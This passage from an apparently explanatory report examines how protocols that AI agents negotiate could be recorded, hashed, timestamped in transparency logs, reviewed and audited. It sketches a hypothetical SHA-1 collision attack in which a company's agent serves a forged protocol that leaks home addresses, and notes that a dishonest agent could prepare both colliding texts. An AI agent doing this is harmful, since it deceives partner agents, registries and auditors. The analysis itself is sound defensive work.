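These drafts appear to come from a different project also called ANP, so they don't show that the other ANP dropped its meta-protocol. Song and Yuan work at two universities in Hong Kong, describe their own software, ClawNet, and don't cite the paper by Chang and colleagues. They considered DIDs, the basis of identity in the other ANP, but rejected them as addresses in favour of names such as `agent://translation/fr-ja`. Their draft expired on 26 September 2026. Like the telecom draft, it is a proposal,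 not a standard, and is evidence only about its own design.

### What other designs write down

The draft by Song and Yuan contains a documentation rule of sorts. Each message carries a number from 0 to 255 that identifies the protocol that should process its contents. Song and Yuan ask the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which keeps such lists for the internet, to assign numbers 4 to 127 under a long-established policy called "Specification Required". Under this policy, a protocol gets a number only if it has a permanent public specification detailed enough for others to implement.

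This is an old and sensible way to make engineers publish their work, but it would not scale to agents, because there are only 124 numbers in the range and any two agents can create a new format. Agents could also easily avoid the rule. They could use number 255, which is reserved for experiments and private use, or put an undocumented format inside a message with a registered number, since the delivery protocol treats the contents as "opaque bytes". If an agent found its partner through a natural-language search, the draft has the message include the original query, partly for auditing. The query could show an auditor why the agent made contact, but not how to read what it sent.

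The Agent Transfer Protocol, another set of individual Internet-Drafts without standing as standards, would replace HTTP for agent traffic. It defines eighteen basic methods, and agents can propose more at runtime. The agent and the server settle each proposal in a single exchange, which would leave much less text to keep than several rounds under ANP. The server also publishes a manifest of what callers can ask of it, which is closer to an agent description than to a record of an agreement. The drafts define several numbered codes for refusals, which would make a log more informative than Agora's bare "rejected".

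Some negotiations settle who will do a job but not the format of the messages. The Agent Capability Negotiation and Binding Protocol builds on the Contract Net, a 1980 scheme in which a manager announces a task, contractors bid for it and the manager awards it to one of them. A record of an award would establish that the tour company had engaged Bob to supply forecasts, but would not by itself help anyone decide whether a precipitation figure of 12 meant millimetres or a percentage.

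*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) discusses this kind of problem using the word "switch", which can mean a network device, an electrical component or a change of strategy. As with Springfield, agents must guess which meaning applies or go through a round of questions. The paper adds that a message can also fail because it leaves something out, even when every word is clear. The weather document's missing time zone is a fair example.

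The paper's remedy is a layer in which agents negotiate meaning and lock the result as a "Shared Context". This text could be very valuable to an investigator because it would contain the definitions that field names only suggest. Locking it would ensure that both agents used the same definitions during the exchange, but somebody would still have to keep a copy afterward.

The table covers the designs whose record-keeping rules are clear enough to compare. The entries for ANP follow Chang and colleagues.

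| Design | What is written | How it is named | Who keeps it | Is keeping it required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | Protocol document | Hash | The agents, wherever they choose | No |
| ANP negotiation | Request, counter-proposals, test data and code | No identifier given | Either agent, if it wants to | No |
| ANP agent description | Profile of one agent | Web address, with an optional link to a DID | The agent's operator | Only the current version, and only if the agent wants others to find it |
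| Song and Yuan's draft | Specification of a numbered protocol | Number from 4 to 127 | Whoever publishes the specification | Yes, to obtain a number |
| Self-evolving coordination study | Rules in force and reasons for changing them | Identifier and version | The system, in write-once logs | Yes, as part of that system's design |

The self-evolving coordination study has the most complete record of the five. This is fairly easy when all the agents belong to one system, because its builder decides what goes into the log. Alice and Bob belong to different companies. Each company could keep its own log, but the logs might disagree, and neither company controls what the other deletes.

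Its idea of recording reasons would suit ANP well, though, because agents that negotiate in natural language have often already given their reasons. For example, Bob might have asked for millimetres in a counter-proposal and explained that Bob's database uses them. The agents would only have to save these messages, together with a final text that states the whole agreement.

Mashayekhi's draft on public deliberation, a proposal by an individual, makes documents append-only, so a correction creates a new entry and leaves the old one readable. Under this rule, Bob could switch from millimetres to inches on a Tuesday, but anyone reading Monday's messages could still look up Monday's definition. Mashayekhi applies the rule to the content of a deliberation, but it would work equally well for a negotiated format if somebody first wrote the format down as a document.

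## How can a record be versioned, dated and kept available?

An append-only store keeps a protocol's old text readable after it is replaced, but a reader also has to know that the old and new texts belong to the same agreement. Agora's hashes don't show this. Suppose the tour company begins selling to Americans, so Alice and Bob replace "°C" with "°F" in the weather document. The new text has a different hash, and a stranger who has only the two hashes cannot tell that one document replaced the other, or that either concerns the weather.

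A stranger with both texts would see that they were similar but might not know which came first. The sample exchange gives the temperature in New York on 1 October as 22.5, which is pleasant in Celsius but well below freezing in Fahrenheit. If the agents changed the unit and forgot to update the sample, a careful reader could work out the order, but an archive shouldn't depend on such an oversight.

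Hashes also change when nothing important has, so two archives can hold the same document under different names unless they compute the hash in the same way. Marro and colleagues replaced the models' Markdown symbols with ordinary typesetting when they printed the weather document, so anyone who copied the text from their appendix and hashed it would probably get the wrong value. Emilov (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a system whose agents first convert each protocol document to a standard form, so that differences in spacing don't produce a new name. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, an individual Internet-Draft, asks designers to specify the exact input bytes, the hash function and how to write the result.

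### Parent links and version numbers

The simplest way to connect the two versions is to put the older version's hash in a field of the newer one. Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, links successive versions of a project this way. Nobody can change the older version undetected, because its hash would no longer match, and a reader who has the latest entry can check every version before it.

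The field is better kept in a separate record that points to the protocol document. If the agents put it inside the document, it becomes part of the text and affects the hash. Two pairs of agents that reached the same Fahrenheit format by different routes would then have different hashes for it, and newcomers would find it harder to reuse. Separate records also let agents return to an earlier document. If Alice and Bob go back to Celsius in the spring and restore the original text, its hash is H1 again. They would then have three dated records, with the first and third pointing to the same document.

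A parent link points only from a newer record to the older one. Somebody who finds H1 in an old log can fetch the Celsius document but can't tell from it that a Fahrenheit version exists. A registry would need an index of the records that name each parent. One parent may have several such records, because Bob could adapt the format differently for another customer.

People also need version identifiers they can say aloud. Aries, an open-source project for software agents that exchange digital credentials, gives each protocol a version number with a major and a minor part, such as 2.1. Aries RFCs' *Semver Rules for Protocols* lets designers change the minor number when they add optional fields or new message types, but requires them to raise the major number when they remove a field or make an optional one compulsory. An agent should reject a message whose major number it doesn't support.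 If only the minor number is newer than its own, it should tentatively accept the message, ignore any fields it doesn't recognise and preferably warn the sender that it has done so.

Under these rules Bob could add an optional humidity field and call the result 1.1, and Alice's old routine would still work. The change to Fahrenheit removes no field and makes nothing compulsory, so it doesn't quite fit any of the changes for which Aries explicitly requires a new major number. But if the agents called it 1.1, Alice's routine might read a reply of 52 as 52°C. The Aries rules build on semantic versioning, a general convention under which any incompatible change needs a new major number, so the new version should be 2.0. An agent has to understand the change to choose the right number, and software can't easily check that choice. A hash needs no such judgement, but it doesn't show whether the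 agents corrected a comma or changed a unit, so it is worth recording both the hash and the version number.

### A minimal record

The table gives records for the two versions of the weather document. The dates are invented. R1 stands for the hash of the first record's document, parent, version, parties and date.

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Document | SHA-256: H1 | SHA-256: H2 |
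| Parent | None | R1 |
| Version | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Parties | Identifiers of Alice and Bob, with the companies they act for | The same |
| Date | 2 March 2026, 09:14 UTC | 14 September 2026, 16:40 UTC |
| Signatures | Alice's and Bob's, over the five fields above | Alice's and Bob's, over the five fields above |
| Storage | Addresses of at least two copies | Addresses of at least two copies |

The signatures don't cover the storage field because it will go out of date first. If the agents signed the addresses too, moving a file to another server would mean signing the record again, and by then one of the companies might no longer exist.

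The document hash guarantees only that a text is the one the record names. It doesn't show who wrote the text, since anybody can hash a copy. Signatures partly address this by showing that whoever held Alice's and Bob's keys accepted the record. They don't prove the date, because the two agents could write the first record in September, date it March, and still sign it validly. The record also doesn't show that anybody used the document, since Alice and Bob could sign the Fahrenheit version and keep exchanging temperatures in Celsius.

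Some developers already keep somewhat similar records. The documentation page *chat protocol* gives an example in which two agents, built with software from the company Fetch.ai, register their protocols in a shared contract called the Almanac. A manifest describes each protocol, its message types and its interactions, and leaves out code that doesn't affect them. A programmer defined those protocols in advance, so the example doesn't show how agents would record a format they had just invented.

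### Keeping the text

A hash tends to outlive its document because every message repeats it. Bob's log might contain H1 ten thousand times while the document sits in one folder on the weather company's server. The folder disappears when somebody closes the account, changes cloud provider or tidies up. After that, an investigator can only guess at the text. If they knew every character except the unit, they could hash a Celsius version and a Fahrenheit version and see which gave H1, but with a single space missing, neither would match.

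Marro and colleagues suggest IPFS, a peer-to-peer network that finds files by their hashes, as one place to store protocol documents. Decentralised storage is not permanent, though. A computer on the network that downloads a file normally keeps a temporary copy, which it may delete to free space unless its operator "pins" the file, telling the computer never to delete it. If nobody pins the weather document, it can vanish from the network even though its address is still correct. Pinning lasts only as long as somebody runs the computer or pays a company to run it.

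Mirrors, which are copies kept by separate organisations, reduce dependence on any one operator. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three mirrors has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing a given document in a year. If the mirrors compare their holdings every year and replace what is missing, the document disappears only when all three lose it in the same year, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. Over seven years the risk is about 0.09 per cent. If nobody checks for seven years, each copy has a 30 per cent chance of being lost (1 − 0.95⁷), and the chance that all three are lost is 2.7 per cent, about thirty times as high. Regular checking therefore matters as much as the number of copies, and hashes make it easy because each mirror can verify its own copy without consulting anyone.

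Mirrors may not be independent of one another. Three mirrors that rent space from the same cloud company can fail together, and a mirror that copies deletions does not protect a document from someone who wants to remove it. In Agora's test with 100 agents, the databases passed documents to their neighbours so that agents could reuse them. The same arrangement could preserve records if separate organisations ran the databases and did not pass on deletions.

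A retention period sets how long a document must stay available, and its starting point matters. If a five-year period starts when agents adopt a format, it could end on the day they send their last message in it. Keeping each document for as long as anyone keeps a log that refers to it would be safer, but a registry can't see private logs, so it would need to use a fixed period after last use instead. The rule also has to cover any document that the format builds on, because a format that starts by citing another document's hash is unreadable without that document.

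The main cost of keeping the records is paying someone to look after them, since disk space is cheap. The weather document has a little over a thousand characters, so a million documents of that size would take up roughly a gigabyte.

### One hash, two documents

All of this relies on nobody being able to find two different texts with the same hash, though such pairs must exist because there are more possible texts than hashes. PyCryptodome's *Crypto.Hash package*, the manual for a cryptography library, calls this property strong collision resistance and says that a hash of *n* bits offers at most *n*/2 bits of security. This is because *k* texts form about *k*²/2 pairs, each with a 1 in 2^*n* chance of matching, so a match becomes likely after hashing roughly 2^(*n*/2) texts. A SHA-1 hash has 160 bits, so finding a collision should take about 2^80 attempts.

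In *The first collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) produced two different files with the same hash more than 100,000 times faster than brute force would have. The work was equivalent to 2^63.1 SHA-1 computations and took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics card time, spread over many machines. The researchers estimated the price at $110,000 on Amazon's cloud, according to TLSeminar's course notes, *Understanding and Securing TLS*. That excludes the time they spent developing the technique, which was two years according to The Register's *'First ever' SHA-1 hash collision calculated* (2017).

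The 2017 method needed both files to begin in the same way, which limits what a forger can do with it. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, removed that restriction with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker starts from any two texts and computes data to append to each so that the hashes match. Schneier, in *New SHA-1 Attack*, quotes their figures of about $45,000 for this attack and $11,000 for an ordinary collision, using cheap rented graphics cards. The researchers' own run used 900 cards for two months and cost $75,000 because prices were higher at the time. They used it to make two encryption keys for different people, such that a signature certifying one key was also valid for the other.

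Leurent and Peyrin concluded that SHA-1 signatures offer "virtually no security in practice". Gutmann (2020), in *Recent improvements on SHA-1 attacks*, objected that this is true only against an attacker with two months and tens of thousands of dollars. Each claim holds for some formats. Nobody would spend that much to falsify a weather format, but falsifying a payment format that thousands of agents use might be worth the money.

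A company could use a SHA-1 collision to get one protocol document approved while agents use another. It writes one version in which "location" means a city and another in which it means the customer's home address, then computes extra data that gives both the same SHA-1 hash. It deposits the harmless version in a registry, where a reviewer reads it and approves the hash. In its messages, the company's agent lists a source that serves the other version. A partner's agent downloads that version, finds that the hash matches and starts sending home addresses.

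The attack works only if the forger prepares both texts. Finding a second text to match one that an honest party has already written is much harder, and nobody has done it for SHA-1. But in the weather negotiation Alice wrote the final version, and a dishonest agent in that position could have prepared both. The appended data also looks like random bytes, so a registry that accepted only readable plain text would probably catch it. These limits are decent reasons not to panic about old documents, but they don't justify using SHA-1 for new ones, because SHA-256 adds only 12 bytes to each hash. A brute-force collision on SHA-256 takes about 2^128 attempts, some 3 × 10^19 times the work of the 2020 attack, and nobody has published a practical shortcut. In 2017, Stevens and colleagues recommended replacing SHA-1 with SHA-256 or the newer SHA-3.

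Agora's 2024 specification nevertheless names SHA-1. It is unclear whether the current software still uses it. PyPI's page for version 0.2.0 doesn't state how the library hashes protocol documents, and the SHA-256 values it lists identify only the library's own download files. Emilov's prototype also uses SHA-1, because its underlying network expects 20-byte identifiers, but the thesis states that any real deployment must change to something like SHA-256. A mandate should therefore specify the hash function rather than accept whatever the agents' software uses.

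A registry can switch from SHA-1 to SHA-256 later for any document whose text it still has. It can compute the new hash from the text and list it beside the SHA-1 name, so that references in old logs still lead to the right document.

### How a transparency log works

Even with a stronger hash, Alice and Bob can still backdate their record. To prevent this, someone else has to date it, preferably in a way that doesn't require everyone to trust them. One option is a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't remove or alter them without risking exposure. Browsers already rely on such logs for website certificates.

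The operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. Take a log with four records, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The operator hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one value is left:

root = H( H( H(*a*), H(*b*) ), H( H(*c*), H(*d*) ) )

H is the hash function. Changing a single letter in any record changes the root. The operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time, and publishes the result. This signed root commits the operator to the log's full contents at that moment.

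Suppose the Fahrenheit record is *c*. To show that it is in the log, the operator gives Alice H(*d*) and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. Alice hashes *c*, combines the result with H(*d*), combines that with the hash of *a* and *b*, and compares the final hash with the signed root. If they match, *c* is in the log. The two hashes from the operator are an inclusion proof, which Alice can check without seeing anyone else's records. The proof and the signed root make up a receipt.

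The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a log of one million records needs about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, these take up 640 bytes, less than the weather document. A log of one billion records would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. When the log grows from four records to eight, the new root is the hash of the old root and the combined hash of the four new records. The operator sends that combined hash, and anyone who kept the old root can hash the two together and check that the result matches the new root. If the operator had changed *b*, the check would fail. The same method works for logs whose sizes aren't powers of two, but it needs a few more hashes.

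A dishonest operator can get round this by maintaining two trees and showing one to Alice and the other to a regulator. Each tree would be internally consistent, so the deception fails only if people compare the roots they have received. A serious log therefore needs independent witnesses that collect signed roots and publish them.

If the witnesses are honest, the log limits what the parties can claim about dates. If the second record is under a root signed at 17:00 on 14 September, it existed by then, and no one can add it later with an earlier date. It may be much older, because Alice and Bob could have agreed in June and waited to file it. They can also establish an earliest date by including the log's latest root in the record before they sign it. Nobody could have known that root in advance, so the record must be newer than the root. Message logs can also show that the agents filed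 late, for example if a message from July cites H2.

Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, apply similar tools to a related problem, recording how people review and correct agents' work. Their basic design has content hashes and an append-only log. Signatures and a transparency log are optional, which keeps the system useful to small operators. The same approach would make protocol records cheaper, but an operator that adds a transparency log after a dispute has begun can't obtain receipts for earlier dates.

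Logging a record doesn't ensure that it stays available either. Operators may log only hashes, to save space or protect secrets, and such a log can still prove when the agents filed a record after every copy of that record has been lost.

### What a receipt does not prove

Bu's draft gives reviewers a useful rule, that a receipt or log entry proves only the statement it records and "does not automatically prove authorization, completeness, or correct execution". All three gaps could affect the weather record. Alice may have had no permission from the tour company to agree to anything, and Bob's routine may send precipitation in inches when the document specifies millimetres. Adding a field such as "approved by a person" wouldn't help much, because the log would record the claim without anybody having checked it.

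Completeness is the hardest of these to establish because a log contains only what people send to it. If Alice and Bob negotiated five formats but filed only three, all three receipts would be valid and every consistency proof would succeed. Finding the other two would require evidence from outside the log, such as a message that cites an unfiled hash.

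## Who can read the records?

A protocol record is useful only to people who are allowed to open it and able to understand it. Often, people meet only one of these conditions. A regulator might hold every document in a registry but have the staff to understand only a few of them. An engineer who would quickly understand a format for weather data may have no right to see it.

### Five circles of readers

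Alice and Bob are the smallest group of readers. Both need the text to write their routines, so they have no reason to hide it from each other. It shows each of them what the other wants or can supply, but it need not reveal much more. In one use that Marro and colleagues describe, Bob must keep the workings of its database private. Alice sends a request in the agreed format, Bob's code turns it into a query, and Alice never sees the database. The conversation that produced the format may reveal more. Anbiaee and colleagues warn that negotiation in Agora can expose agents' reasoning and metadata. They inferred this from the design rather than from incidents, but it is plausible. If Bob explains that it prefers millimetres because a particular supplier uses them, Alice learns who the supplier is. Companies that keep negotiation transcripts for use in disputes should therefore restrict access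 to them more tightly than to the finished documents.

The companies that operate the agents may gain the most from reading the records, because perhaps nobody there read the agreement before it took effect. If Alice had agreed to send customers' home addresses with every request, the tour company would want to know. It could also give the document to a competing weather service and ask for a quote. Letting a company read its own agent's agreements gives up almost no secrecy, but it takes staff time. It may also make managers uncomfortable, since a manager who has read a faulty format can't later claim that nobody knew about it.

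A registry's operator sees records from many companies, so if somebody discovers that a payment format doesn't specify a currency, the operator can find every pair of agents that uses it and warn them. But the operator also learns who deals with whom. If the tour company has never sold a tour in Norway and files a format with a Norwegian ferry line, anyone who sees the names and the date can guess its plans without opening the document. For a weather format, the names are probably more sensitive than the text. To reveal less, parties could use a separate identifier for each relationship, and the registry could publish only the month of each filing. Somebody would still have to know which company stood behind each identifier in order to pass on the warning about the currency.

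Auditors and authorities can use the documents to decode logs and to compare the files of two companies in a dispute. An auditor might leak the text or also work for a competitor, but professional secrecy rules reduce this risk. Authorities' legal powers determine whether they can see the documents. One company's files may not be enough, though. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for deploying agents across organisations, points out that no single log captures the full chain of reasoning when several agents contribute to a decision. The chain of agents behind a meal order in Agora's test is an example.

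The public includes customers, researchers, competitors and attackers. Customers could find out which facts about them pass between companies, and researchers could look for faults that the companies had missed. Competitors could learn trade secrets. If a hotel chain's format has a field for the likelihood that a guest will cancel, any reader can tell that the chain predicts cancellations. The prediction model stays hidden, because a protocol document describes messages and leaves out the method. This is the usual reply to concerns about trade secrets, and it is a good one when the company only needs to protect its method. Sometimes, though, the company also needs to hide that the field exists, and it can't take back a document it has published.

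### Does publication help attackers?

A protocol document lists what an agent accepts, and a careful reader can also work out what it fails to cover. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, used language models to search the public specifications of 5G mobile networks for situations the rules leave open. They then tested two independent implementations and found 60 cases in which the two behaved differently. In one case, a command to close some of a phone's data sessions includes a session that is no longer active. One implementation ignores that entry and closes the rest, while the other disconnects the phone completely. An attacker who could insert one false session number could use this difference to cut people off.

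The attacker could have found this fault in the same public text, but the researchers needed that text too, as would anyone trying to fix the fault. *AgentRFC*'s findings about ACP-Client likewise came from reading a specification. Keeping a format secret hinders attackers as well as the people who find and fix faults, and it hinders attackers less than it seems to when the service is open to all. Bob will negotiate with any customer, so an attacker can become a customer and receive the document. For a service like Bob's, publication therefore probably reduces security only slightly. Secrecy protects more when agents choose their partners carefully, as two banks would. A small group of outside reviewers could then read the format under a confidentiality agreement.

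Publishing old versions also creates a risk that agents will use them. Agents in Agora can accept the hash of an earlier document. Anbiaee and colleagues warn that outdated or forged documents could spread through the network and lead agents back to insecure formats. Investigators still need the old versions, so a registry can keep them available but mark them as withdrawn and leave them out of the search results for agents looking for a format to use.

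### Publishing the hash and withholding the text

A company can also publish a document's hash and show the text only to an auditor. After an incident, the auditor hashes the text the company hands over and compares the result with the published hash. If the two match, the company has not changed the text since publishing the hash. Everyone else can count the records and see when the company filed them, but can't read them.

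Agent Accord is a draft specification for dealings between websites and the automated crawlers that visit them. The website publishes its terms, both sides sign a receipt for what they accepted, and a public transparency log serves as an "audit anchor". So far the draft consists of templates and guidance, and it does not claim that any receipt exchange or production log is in operation.

A plain hash hides a long, unusual document well, but it hides a short and predictable one badly. Suppose a competitor has seen Bob's usual template and lacks only a few details of the format Bob agreed with Alice. There might be three possible temperature units, three measures of precipitation, four date formats, and any selection from a list of ten weather conditions. The number of possible documents is

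3 × 3 × 4 × 2^10 = 36,864.

At an assumed rate of a million hashes a second, a computer would try them all in about 0.04 seconds. The one whose hash matches the public hash is the secret document. The competitor must get every character right, so an odd space could defeat the attack. But Emilov's system converts documents to a standard form before hashing them, which is useful for other reasons but removes this accidental protection. Nobody has to guess the text of documents in general circulation, because anyone with a copy can hash it and look for companies that have filed the same one.

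Adding a secret random value prevents both. The company generates a fresh 256-bit value *r* for each record, joins it to the front of the document *d*, and publishes

*c* = H(*r* ‖ *d*),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings. The competitor would now have to test each of the 36,864 documents with each possible *r*, which comes to about 4 × 10^81 attempts. The auditor receives *r* and *d* from the company and needs to compute only one hash. Two companies that file identical texts will publish different values, so nobody can tell from those values that the texts match.

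This protection is easy to lose by accident. Agora's optional list of supported protocols shows plain hashes at a public address, so an agent that lists the format there removes the protection. If Alice and Bob publish signatures on a record that contains the plain hash, a competitor can also test guesses against those signatures, so Alice and Bob should sign *c* instead. The company also has to store *r* with the document, because an auditor who has only the text can't check it against *c*.

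Withholding the text also makes review harder. The registry can't warn everyone who uses a faulty payment format, because the same text appears under a different value in every record. Auditors can't tell from the values which records deserve attention, so each public entry would need a label such as "payments" or "health data". Nobody could check the company's label until an auditor opened the document.

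### Why a readable document can be hard to understand

Permission to read a document doesn't help much if its meaning depends on other documents. Dang and colleagues found an example in the rules for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. One document requires a server to raise a serial number after an update but doesn't specify by how much, and another allows any positive step. The same three-change update raised the number by one on two servers and by three on another. The researchers had to check that no other DNS document specified the amount before they could call this a gap. Agora also lets protocol documents build on one another, so a reviewer might have to fetch several to understand one.

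People who review documents one at a time can miss inconsistencies between them. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents repeatedly auditing the files that specified another multi-agent system. In early rounds, each agent read a single file. In later rounds, agents read the specifications for the producer and the consumer of some data together, to check that both used the same field names and structures. Human reviewers of negotiated formats would also need to read both sides' specifications together.

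Undefined cases are harder to notice than bad references because nothing on the page draws attention to them. Dang and colleagues distinguish a gap, where the text has no rule for a situation, from a fork, where the text allows two or more incompatible readings. The weather document has a gap because it doesn't specify a reply for places Bob doesn't cover, and a fork because it doesn't specify a time zone, so Alice could mean the day in London and Bob the day in New York. Of the 145 faults that two experts both accepted in the 5G specifications, 105 were forks and 40 were gaps, so a reviewer who looks only for missing rules would overlook many faults.

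### How well do people review such documents?

No published study appears to have asked people to review protocols that agents negotiated. The closest is *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025), in which Claude and Llama turned Canadian food safety rules into 60 specifications in Gherkin, a format that describes software behaviour in short "Given, When, Then" steps. The average specification was roughly as long as the weather document. Ten students with training in software testing assessed 12 each, so every specification had two readers.

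The students rated the specifications mostly or fully clear in all 120 assessments, and mostly or fully complete in 94 per cent, but their comments mention omissions and invented content. They judged three specifications implausible, but both readers objected to only one of these. Hassani and colleagues had no answer key and did not time the work, so the ratings reflect the students' impressions and do not measure how many faults they missed. The students could also compare each specification with the law behind it, whereas a reviewer of Alice and Bob's format has no earlier text to compare it with.

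Two studies of security reviews give a better idea of what people miss, although people, not AI agents, wrote the documents reviewed. In *An Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2019), researchers planted defects in software requirements and asked graduate students to find them. Students who followed a guided method found a median of 69 per cent, against 23 per cent for those who worked from a general list of security requirements and defect types. A later report, *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), lists ten reviews that took between 30 and 60 minutes, averaging about 45. No reviewer found more than two of the four planted ambiguities, and three found none. Ten reviews are a small sample, but the result is a bad sign for protocol documents, because ambiguity is one of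 the main defects a reviewer should look for in them.

Sample messages may save reviewers some time. In *Improving Examples in Web API Specifications using Iterated-Calls In-Context Learning* (2025), six experienced developers read interface specifications with and without machine-generated examples. They finished faster with the examples but did not answer more questions correctly, and one complained that examples fill a specification with "too much junk". The sample exchange in the weather document probably helps a newcomer read faster without making errors in the format easier to spot.

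### The reading load

Even good reviewers would struggle with the number of documents. Suppose a registry receives 10,000 new documents a day and each reviewer can read for six hours a day, or 360 minutes. The number of reviewers needed is the number of documents multiplied by the minutes each document takes, divided by 360. The quantities in the table are invented for illustration, except for the 45 minutes, which is about the average from the ten security reviews.

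| What people read | Documents per day | Minutes each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, quickly | 10,000 | 6 | 167 |
| Everything, with a security review | 10,000 | 45 | 1,250 |
| One document from each group of near-copies | 2,000 | 45 | 250 |
| The riskiest tenth of those | 200 | 45 | 25 |

A government could employ 25 reviewers without much trouble, but 1,250 would be a large agency devoted to reading message formats. A practical review system therefore has to cut 10,000 documents to 200 without discarding the ones that matter.

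Merging near-copies removes the most work in this example. Similar formats arose independently in Agora's test, and a busy registry would collect many more. Dang and colleagues had a related problem with repeated findings. Their program looked for findings that shared a category and key terms, then compared numerical representations of their meaning and removed any that were too similar. Protocol documents need more care, because the Celsius and Fahrenheit versions of the weather format differ by one character and would count as copies by any measure of similarity. A registry should group such documents and show the reviewer the differences, but never drop one.

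A fault in a popular format affects more people, which is a reason to rank formats by use. But a registry receives documents and doesn't see traffic, so operators would have to report how often they used each format. Ranking by use would also put a rarely used format low on the list even if it moved a great deal of money. Ranking by risk avoids this by putting formats that involve payments, health data or permission to run code first. Software can identify these by their field names, but it could miss a home address in a field called "ref". Dang and colleagues' program also predicted from the specification how serious each fault would be. Its prediction exactly matched the observed result in 63 per cent of the cases that the researchers confirmed by testing, so such predictions can help reviewers choose what to read first but aren't reliable enough to justify skipping a format.

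Reviewers should therefore also read some documents at random. If 2 per cent of documents share a fault, 50 random picks have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^50), though the reviewer must still recognise the fault. Random reading will rarely find a single dangerous format among 10,000, since 50 picks a day would include it once in 200 days on average.

Machine summaries could shorten all of these jobs, but they introduce errors. *RFCLLM* (2026), a test of how well language models interpret protocol specifications, notes that earlier work often assumed the models understood perfectly and warns that this may not be true. Dang and colleagues gave two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whole specifications and let them look for faults in their own way. Only 244 of the 530 findings were genuine. In another 185, the models mistook deliberate flexibility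 in the standard for an oversight. The researchers' own method, which breaks the task into narrow questions, did much better even with a smaller model. Expert reading or a check of the two programs' code supported 185 of its 197 findings, and each cost no more than 38 cents, cheap enough for a registry to use the method on every document it receives.

False alarms waste a reviewer's time, but omissions are worse because the reviewer has no cue to look for them. In a comparison on four procedures, Claude Opus 5 working alone fully recovered only 14 of 36 faults that the structured method had found. Adding a second model helps because different models tend to find different faults, but it can't guarantee that none were missed. Models are also unreliable judges of summaries. *Agent4Spec* (2026), which presents a system that revises interface specifications, used only the most capable models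 to grade the system's summaries and still had three software developers check the grades, because earlier research had found that even the best model often misjudges.

A summary is safer if it quotes the clause behind each claim, because a reviewer can then check a claim such as "precipitation in millimetres" against the document in a few seconds. To measure omissions, some reviewers would have to read a sample of documents in full before seeing the summaries, then count the faults the summaries left out.

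## Do the records capture what agents actually do?

Reviewers could read every document in a registry without finding a fault and still know little about the messages that agents send. An agent may send messages that cite no document, or that cite one but don't follow it. It helps to measure these problems separately, because the first leaves an investigator with no document to read and the second leaves them with a misleading one.

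### Coverage and conformance

*Coverage* is the share of messages between agents that refer to a stored protocol document. *Conformance* is the share of those messages that obey the document they refer to. Suppose a tour company's agents exchange 1,000 messages with other companies' agents in a day. Of these, 700 cite a stored document, and 665 of the 700 obey it. Then

coverage = 700 / 1,000 = 70%,

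conformance = 665 / 700 = 95%.

Multiplying the two gives 66.5%, the share of all traffic that is both documented and conforming. An investigator who used the stored documents to decode the log would get about two-thirds of it right.

Of the other 335 messages, the 35 that cite a document but don't follow it are more harmful than those that cite none. When a message cites nothing, the investigator at least knows that a document is missing. When a message breaks the document it cites, the investigator will decode it wrongly and have no reason to doubt the result. For example, if Bob's routine sends 0.47, meaning inches of rain, under a document that specifies millimetres, the investigator will mistake a wet day for a dry one.

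An operator that publishes conformance alone can easily inflate it. In the example, the operator could stop citing a document in the 35 faulty messages. Conformance would rise to 100 per cent, but coverage would fall to 66.5 per cent, so the product of the two would not change. But a vague document can inflate the product too. If the weather document required only that each message be a string, every message would conform. The figures are therefore meaningful only when a reviewer has found the documents specific enough to implement.

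No published study appears to have measured coverage or conformance for agents that negotiate protocols in ordinary use. The costs of Agora's test with 100 agents imply coverage of very roughly 89 per cent, since about one query in nine seems to have been handled in English. Marro and colleagues also found that the agents called their models less often as documents accumulated, so coverage probably started below that figure and ended above it. They did not measure conformance.

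### How many messages does somebody have to check?

Software can count citations in every message, but somebody may have to check by hand whether a message obeys its document in meaning as well as form. Auditors would therefore work from samples. Suppose an auditor picks 300 messages at random from a month's documented traffic and finds no violations. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is

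(1 − *p*)^300.

For *p* = 1%, this comes to 0.049. A violation rate of 1 per cent or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, a clean sample of *n* messages puts the rate below about 3/*n* with the same confidence, so the auditor would need about 3,000 clean messages to put it below 0.1 per cent. If the auditor instead found 15 violations among the 300 messages, the estimated rate would be 5 per cent, give or take about 2.5 percentage points.

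This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor misses half of them, a clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 2 per cent.

A low average violation rate can also hide one badly broken connection, because faults in code recur. Suppose a company's agents send a million documented messages a month, and one routine produces 2,000 of them, all wrong. The overall violation rate is only 0.2 per cent, and a random sample of 300 messages has a 45 per cent chance of including any from that routine (1 − 0.998^300). Checking a few messages from every routine would work better, since a fault that affects every message shows up in the first one. To find faults that depend on unusual input, such as a temperature below zero, the auditor has to look for messages with unusual values, or make some up and send them to the routine.

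The auditor draws the sample from a log, so no sampling method can select messages that are missing from it. A perfect conformance result is therefore no evidence that the log is complete.

### Traffic that leaves no record

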